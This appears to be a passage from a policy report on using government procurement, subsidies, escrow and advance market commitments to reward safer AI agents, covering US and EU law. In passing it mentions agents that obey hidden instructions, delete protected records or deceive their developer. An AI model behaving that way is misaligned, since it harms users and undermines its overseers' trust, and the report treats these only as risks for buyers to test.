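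For a health ministry, many of the outsiders are its own patients. If they would suffer $40 million of the $60 million in outside harm, and the ministry counted that in full, the safer agent would be worth $65 million to it, well above the $40 million cost. The ministry would willingly buy the safer agent, but it would test for harms in its own work, such as wrong doses and leaked medical records, because nobody there would be responsible for what the same model did at a bank. It might even want fewer refusals on some subjects, as the CDC did, because its scientists have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs.

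The independent fund wouldn't use the agents, so it wouldn't lose time or capability by insisting on safety. Its charter could require it to count everyone's losses equally. It would still need departments to take the product, as the vaccine donors needed health ministries, but it could persuade them by paying part of the price. The department that counted outsiders' losses at 10% of their value was $9 million short, so a subsidy slightly above that would change its choice and secure benefits worth far more than the subsidy.

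The same subsidy wouldn't work on the defence ministry. If the ministry also counted outsiders' losses at ten cents on the dollar, the fund would have to pay it $209 million to secure $85 million in benefits. A fund can therefore correct for a buyer's indifference to other people's safety, but it can't sensibly pay a buyer to give up powers it badly wants to keep.

An independent fund has drawbacks as well. Because it never uses the agents, it might choose a test that looks impressive but misses what goes wrong in a real office. Ministers would also appoint its board and set its budget, so it would not be fully independent. A sensible division would have the fund provide the money and set the pass mark, a separate laboratory run the tests, and departments choose among the agents that pass. The defence ministry could still buy other agents with its own money, so the fund's conditions would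 have the least effect on military use, where mistakes can kill people.

### Who should decide lawful uses

Anthropic's case faces a serious objection, which Hegseth put crudely when he complained of "unelected tech executives". Voters elect governments, not software companies. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and on this view a company that sells to the military isn't entitled to add rules of its own. If Anthropic can forbid one lawful use because it considers that use dangerous, another developer can forbid a use because it dislikes the government's immigration policy or allies. Because there are only a few frontier developers, such limits could give their executives real power over public policy.

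Supporters of safety conditions also need the argument that elections give a government the authority to set terms for what it buys. When a government refuses to buy models that fail a safety test, it uses public money to demand something the law doesn't require. Anyone who thinks it has the authority to do this has to accept that it also has the authority to set bad terms.

Anthropic's defenders can accept that the government decides how to fight wars and still argue that a company may decline to sell. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch to a competitor, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose one. On this view, the limits gave Anthropic no veto, because the Pentagon could lawfully carry out the same operation with another model. This argument is weaker when no other model is good enough, because a sole supplier that refuses a use comes close to having a veto. That is one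 more reason for a government to keep several suppliers approved.

The more important reply is that the law may not protect people who aren't parties to the contract. In a secret programme, the government's own lawyers often decide what is lawful, and the people under surveillance may never find out. Foreigners affected by an autonomous weapon have no vote in American elections. Laws also lag behind technology, and a vendor's limit can protect people in the years before the legislature acts. For example, an agency may lawfully buy many kinds of personal data one at a time, and an AI system can combine them into a profile that would once have taken a team of investigators weeks.

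But a contract gives people weak protection from a government agency. Anthropic couldn't see whether the Pentagon obeyed its two limits, the limits could be dropped in the next negotiation, and a competitor without them was ready to take the work. People's protection shouldn't depend on which company won the contract. Congress could instead prohibit particular uses, or require human control of particular weapons, for every agency and every model. The Pentagon would then follow rules made by elected representatives, and a developer could accept "all lawful uses" without giving up those two limits.

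## Legal limits and the credibility of the promise

A government that wants safer models in January 2027 may have lost interest, or the money, by 2029. Developers know this, so a promise that officials can withdraw will change training less than its headline value suggests. Take a developer that expects $100 million in profit from the sale and has an even chance of passing the test. If the promise has to survive three annual budgets, with an 85 percent chance each time, the most the developer should spend on extra safety work is

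0.5 × 0.85³ × $100 million ≈ $31 million.

If nobody could break the promise, the figure would be $50 million. The developer will also discount the promise if a new minister might tighten the limit on forbidden actions after training ends.

### Money that Congress hasn't voted

In the United States, the Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit money that Congress hasn't yet appropriated, unless another law allows it. Under a related rule, an agency can generally spend one fiscal year's money only on that year's needs, so it can't use its 2027 budget to pay for ordinary use of a model in 2029. It can promise to buy "subject to the availability of funds", but a later Congress would still decide whether to fund the purchase.

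Agencies can sign multi-year contracts, usually for up to five years. A civilian agency must set aside money for at least the first year and for the estimated cost of ending the contract early. If Congress doesn't fund a later year, the contract ends and the supplier gets a cancellation payment. This works for buying the same product every year from a known supplier, but the imagined $500 million commitment has no supplier yet and involves no purchases for two years. For defence goods, the law also requires that the design be stable and the technical risks not excessive, which would be hard to show for a model that hasn't been trained.

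Even when funds are available, the government can usually end a contract for its own convenience. The supplier recovers payment for work already done and some costs of stopping, but not the profit it expected on the remaining work. This right is so basic to federal contracting that in 1963, in G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States, a court read it into an Army housing contract that had left it out. Courts will generally stop a termination only if officials acted in bad faith or clearly abused their discretion.

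An advance market commitment (AMC) gives developers even less protection if it is only a published offer. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on safety training in 2027 and the government withdraws the offer in 2028. The developer may have no contract, and so no right to compensation.

### Project BioShield's reserve fund

Congress can bind future budgets when it wants to. Few customers other than governments want an anthrax vaccine, so companies had little reason to develop one. In a 2003 spending law, Congress put about $5.6 billion into a Special Reserve Fund, available until 2013. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 then let the health department sign contracts for medical countermeasures that might be up to eight years from approval, and pay mostly on delivery.

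Companies no longer had to depend on each year's budget, but Congress later took more than $2 billion out of the BioShield fund, mostly for earlier-stage research on countermeasures. After 2013, Congress went back to funding BioShield year by year.

The first big contract shows that reliable funding isn't enough. In 2004 the government agreed to pay VaxGen, a small company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. Congress changed the law that same month to allow larger milestone payments. GAO found that officials had signed the contract before the vaccine was mature enough, and that nobody knew then what data the Food and Drug Administration would want before allowing emergency use. A frontier developer has far more cash than VaxGen had, but it could face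 the same uncertainty about what counts as proof of safety.

Congress can also create a debt without providing the money first. The Affordable Care Act said that the government "shall pay" health insurers part of their losses in the first three years of its new insurance markets. Congress then blocked the main sources of funding. In Maine Community Health Options v. United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the government still owed the money, about $12 billion, but some of the insurers had closed by then. A law promising to pay any developer whose model passes could be just as binding, though the money could also come too late for some developers.

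### What an American contract may require

A promise can also fail if a court strikes down its safety conditions, and that risk depends largely on who imposes them. The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the president set purchasing policy for the whole government to make buying economical and efficient. In 1979 an appeals court upheld an order by President Carter that made large contractors follow guidelines on wage and price increases. The court required a sufficiently close link between the order and those goals, and found one because the guidelines could hold down the government's own costs.

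President Biden relied on the same law in 2021 when he required contractors to have their employees vaccinated against Covid-19, arguing that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days. Three federal appeals courts ruled against the mandate. One of them, the Fifth Circuit, worried that the same argument would let a president order contractors' employees to lose weight. The Ninth Circuit accepted the government's argument, but Biden ended the mandate in May 2023, before the Supreme Court settled the disagreement.

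A limit on how often the delivered agent deletes protected records should satisfy any of these courts, since deleted records cost the government money. A presidential order that made every AI supplier test its unreleased models would be much closer to the vaccine mandate. The government could argue that an AI catastrophe would also cost it money, but that reasoning could justify almost any public safety rule.

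Federal law separately limits the requirements an individual agency can write for itself, allowing restrictive conditions only as far as the agency's needs require or another law authorises them. A prospective bidder can challenge a condition on this ground before the deadline for bids. An agency is therefore much safer justifying a safety test by its staff's need for an agent that keeps records intact than by a wish to change how the industry trains models. Congress could remove most of this difficulty by writing the condition into law, as it did for accessible technology in Section 508.

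Congress is also limited by the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from using its money to make people give up constitutional rights. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court distinguished conditions that define what the money pays for from those that control what recipients say outside the funded programme. So an agency can require the AI agent it buys to refuse to write phishing emails, but a clause that made the developer announce that AI might cause human extinction would be hard to defend. A clause that controlled what the developer's commercial chatbot says about politics might be too, though courts haven't settled how far a model's output counts as its developer's speech. Anthropic's win in California rested partly on related protections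 for speech.

Another obstacle is that, since 1994, agencies have had to prefer commercial products where these meet their needs, and to buy them on terms close to those ordinary customers get. Officials can get a waiver to add an unusual safety clause, but they have to justify it. In 2018 an appeals court ruled for Palantir because the Army had planned to pay for a custom intelligence system without properly checking whether a commercial product would meet its needs. A developer with a finished model could bring a similar case against a commitment to pay for a safer one. The agency's best defence would be to run its test on existing models first and show that none passes.

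The Pentagon can avoid many of these rules by using an "other transaction", a flexible type of agreement that it used with OpenAI in 2025. That gives officials more freedom to write safety terms or to leave them out.

### The European link to the subject matter

European law distinguishes more explicitly between the product and the rest of the firm. Under the EU's 2014 directive on public contracts, conditions must be linked to the contract's subject matter, meaning what the authority is buying. They can cover how a supplier produces, delivers or sells it, even when the finished product looks no different. For example, a city can ask for fair-trade coffee. But the directive doesn't allow requirements about a supplier's general corporate policy.

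An Austrian electricity tender shows how this limits a buyer that wants to change a market. The buyers expected to use about 22.5 gigawatt hours a year. They gave extra points to bidders for renewable electricity they could supply beyond that amount, though the excess could only have gone to other customers. In EVN and Wienstrom (2003), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this criterion had no link to the contract's subject matter. The court also objected that the buyers couldn't check the bidders' figures.

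A government that rewards an AI developer for protecting the developer's other customers has nearly the same problem. The table gives a rough view of how the four levels of reach would fare. Courts haven't ruled on clauses like these for AI models.

| What the condition applies to | Under the EU rule | For a US agency without a special law |
|---|---|---|
| The delivered copy | Clearly allowed | Allowed if it serves the agency's needs |
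| How the developer trained that model | Probably allowed, as part of production | Harder, because the agency must explain why testing the product isn't enough |
| Copies sold to other customers | Doubtful, for the reason in the electricity case | Doubtful, unless the agency can show a benefit to itself |
| Unreleased models across the firm | Very hard, unless a model helped to build the product | Very hard, with the same exception |

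The exception in the last row could matter a lot. If an internal model wrote the agent's training data, a condition on that model concerns how the product the government is buying was made. This condition is therefore the easiest to defend in court, as well as the easiest to justify in practice.

European authorities have one tool for judging the whole firm: they can exclude a bidder for grave professional misconduct or for serious failures in an earlier public contract. Lying about a safety test would be strong grounds for exclusion. But exclusion must be proportionate, and authorities can use it only after something has gone wrong. A firm can also regain eligibility by reorganising staff or setting up internal audits.

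### Why research contracts escape the rules

Pre-commercial procurement (PCP) gives European buyers more freedom because it falls outside the EU procurement directives. The directives cover a research contract only if the buyer keeps all the benefits for its own use and pays the whole cost. A PCP doesn't meet the first condition, because suppliers keep their intellectual property and can sell the results to others. The European Commission set out this reasoning in 2007. It also treated the research stage as outside the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, so buyers don't have to open it to firms from every country that signed.

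A department could lose the exemption from the directives if it insisted on owning a safety test outright to keep the questions secret. If it pays more than the market price, it may be giving the supplier illegal state aid. It also can't promise the winner of the research competition a large order, because buying finished products requires a separate tender under the full rules, so a PCP is poorly suited to a purchase commitment.

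Buyers in EU-funded projects must declare an interest in deploying at least one successful solution, according to Bos's *Legal aspects of EU calls supporting PCP*. This is much weaker than a commitment to buy, and a supplier would be unwise to borrow against it. Bos also describes an unusual safeguard that lets buyers demand ownership of the intellectual property if a supplier uses the results against the public interest, including security. For example, a start-up could lose ownership of a tool for testing agents if it turned it into a tool for attacking them.

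The 2014 directive already has a procedure, the innovation partnership, that comes closer to an advance promise. It lets an authority pay for research and then buy the result without a new tender, as long as the product meets performance levels and cost limits agreed at the start. A safety threshold could be one of those performance levels.

### The reform of 2026

The EU is now rewriting these rules. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation that would replace three directives and apply directly in every member state. It would cut the number of procedures from five to three, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*.

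The proposal keeps the requirement of a link to the contract's subject matter, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. It would also treat the working conditions of people who carry out a contract as linked to its subject matter. Legislators could do the same for the safety of the models used to build an AI product, which would settle whether the link exists in cases like the one above. The proposal would require public buyers to consider security risks such as cyberattacks and dependence on foreign suppliers. This requirement might help justify tests of whether an agent obeys hidden instructions, but it is less obviously useful against a model that deceives its developer.

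A new innovation procedure would let buyers start from a problem instead of a fixed specification. According to *From three Directives to one Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, buyers would consult the market, test and validate solutions, then buy directly from the successful participants. This looks well suited to safety requirements, because a department could work out a safety test with several developers before committing to a threshold.

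Pre-commercial procurement (PCP) would move to a separate law, the proposed European Innovation Act. Buyers would normally admit only bidders from the EU and a few associated countries, and at least half of the research would have to take place there, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act*. Buyers could admit firms from other countries if too few suitable bidders came forward. An American frontier developer might also bid through a European subsidiary, unless the buyer excluded foreign-controlled firms on security grounds. Defence buyers would not have to follow the new research rules.

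None of this is law yet. At the end of October, the procurement proposal was still before the Parliament and the Council, according to FSFE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026). FSFE, which campaigns for free software, wants public bodies to have the right to study, modify and share the software they buy. Most closed models couldn't meet that demand, but the right to study alone would be a strong access condition.

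The EU institutions aim to finish negotiations by the last quarter of 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Public Procurement Act* (2026). The proposal was already delayed from July to September, and Loyens & Loeff expect a fight over how far to favour European suppliers. The new rules would apply only two years after entering into force, probably in late 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, so a tender launched in 2027 would fall under the current rules.

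### Making the promise harder to break

A government that can't bind its successors by goodwill can put some of its choices out of its own reach.

| Method | Main risk it reduces | Main risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Money in escrow | A later budget cut | Officials may still fail a good model to get the money back |
| Independent body that decides who qualifies | A buyer that changes its mind about the standard | There may be no money when a model passes |
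| Contract the supplier can enforce | Cancellation without compensation | Years in court |
| Private or multi-government fund | A change of government in one country | The fund may have no use for the product |

Under escrow, the government hands the money to a third party, which releases it when a model passes. If escrow raised the chance of payment from 61 to 90 percent, the developer in the first example could justify spending $45 million on safety instead of $31 million. The main drawback is that ministers can't spend the $500 million on anything else for two years. Interest is a smaller concern, since the escrow agent can invest the money in government bonds. American agencies would also need permission from Congress, because federal law generally bans paying before delivery.

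The pneumococcal vaccine AMC used a variant of this. Donors signed binding pledges, and the World Bank committed to provide the money on schedule even if a donor paid late. Manufacturers could therefore rely on the bank's credit instead of trusting six donors. The pilot's independent committee decided which vaccines qualified. These two protections work best together, because a committee without money can't pay anyone, and a buyer that both holds the money and decides what qualifies has an incentive to reject products to avoid paying.

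Enforceable contracts can be very durable. Britain guarantees new wind farms an electricity price for 20 years (15 in earlier rounds) through contracts with a state-owned company, which collects the money through a levy on electricity suppliers rather than from each budget. For AI, a government could sign a conditional contract with each developer in 2027, before training starts, that includes a fixed payment if the government cancels. If that payment were $30 million to a developer whose model passes, then with the odds from the first example, the most the developer would spend on safety would rise from about $31 million to $36 million. The gain is modest, but the government pays nothing extra if it keeps its promise.

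Frontier, a fund for removing carbon dioxide from the air, shows that buyers can make large purchase commitments without a government. It launched in 2022 with commitments of $925 million from companies including Stripe, Alphabet and Shopify. Before that, buyers had spent only about $30 million in total on carbon removal, according to *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*. Frontier turns its general pledge into contracts with particular suppliers. In the first, made in 2023, it promised Charm Industrial $53 million for removing 112,000 tons between 2024 and 2030.

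A private fund needs no appropriation, and neither the Procurement Act nor the EU's subject-matter rule applies to it. It could make payment depend on how a developer treats its unreleased models. But a safe office agent does little good unless somebody uses it in place of a more dangerous one, whereas the carbon removal that Frontier's members buy helps the climate without anyone having to use it. It may also be hard to find rich companies that aren't AI developers, investors in them or large customers. Alphabet, for example, would have a conflict of interest in helping to set a test for Google's models.

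Several governments could set up a joint fund, which would survive an election in any one country. In Europe, though, a fund that governments mostly finance or control may count as a public buyer, and the subject-matter rule would then apply to it too. Running the fund through an international organisation with its own purchasing rules might avoid this.

### A firm promise to an outdated standard

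All of these methods also make a bad promise harder to withdraw. If every leading model easily passed the 2027 test by 2029, the government would pay $500 million for safety it would have got anyway. By then, agents might be running projects for weeks without supervision, with dangers that a test of short office tasks misses completely. Departments might also keep an old model in service only because it is the one that qualified.

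A government buying AI models could make the money firm and the standard partly adjustable, unlike the vaccine AMC, which banned tightening the standard. The government could put the whole $500 million in escrow, pay it out in five rounds, and have an independent body publish the limit for each round a year ahead. A year is enough to influence the training of at least one new model. To protect developers from a sudden jump, the government could promise at the start that the limit will always lie between one in 1,000 and one in 5,000.

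The tighter end of that range is expensive to check. A test for one in 5,000 would need 85,000 situations to be as reliable as the draft profile's test of 17,000. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take about 28,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work. The independent body would need a budget for this from the start.

Developers will still worry that a stricter limit could wipe out their investment. The government could share this risk by paying 70 percent of the price for a model that meets only the previous round's limit and the full price for one that meets the new limit. A developer that trained for the old limit would lose only 30 percent of its payment and would still have a good reason to keep improving.

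European buyers would have to write such adjustments into the original contract. Under the current rules, a material change, such as one that might have altered who took part or who won, needs a new tender. A review clause avoids this if it is clear and doesn't give the buyer unlimited discretion, so a published range and timetable would be legally much safer than a right to "update safety requirements as appropriate". The proposed regulation would allow changes of up to 15 percent of a contract's initial value without a new procedure, according to Loyens & Loeff. That would make it easier to add money or tests, but it is less clear how to express a stricter safety limit as a percentage of the contract's value.
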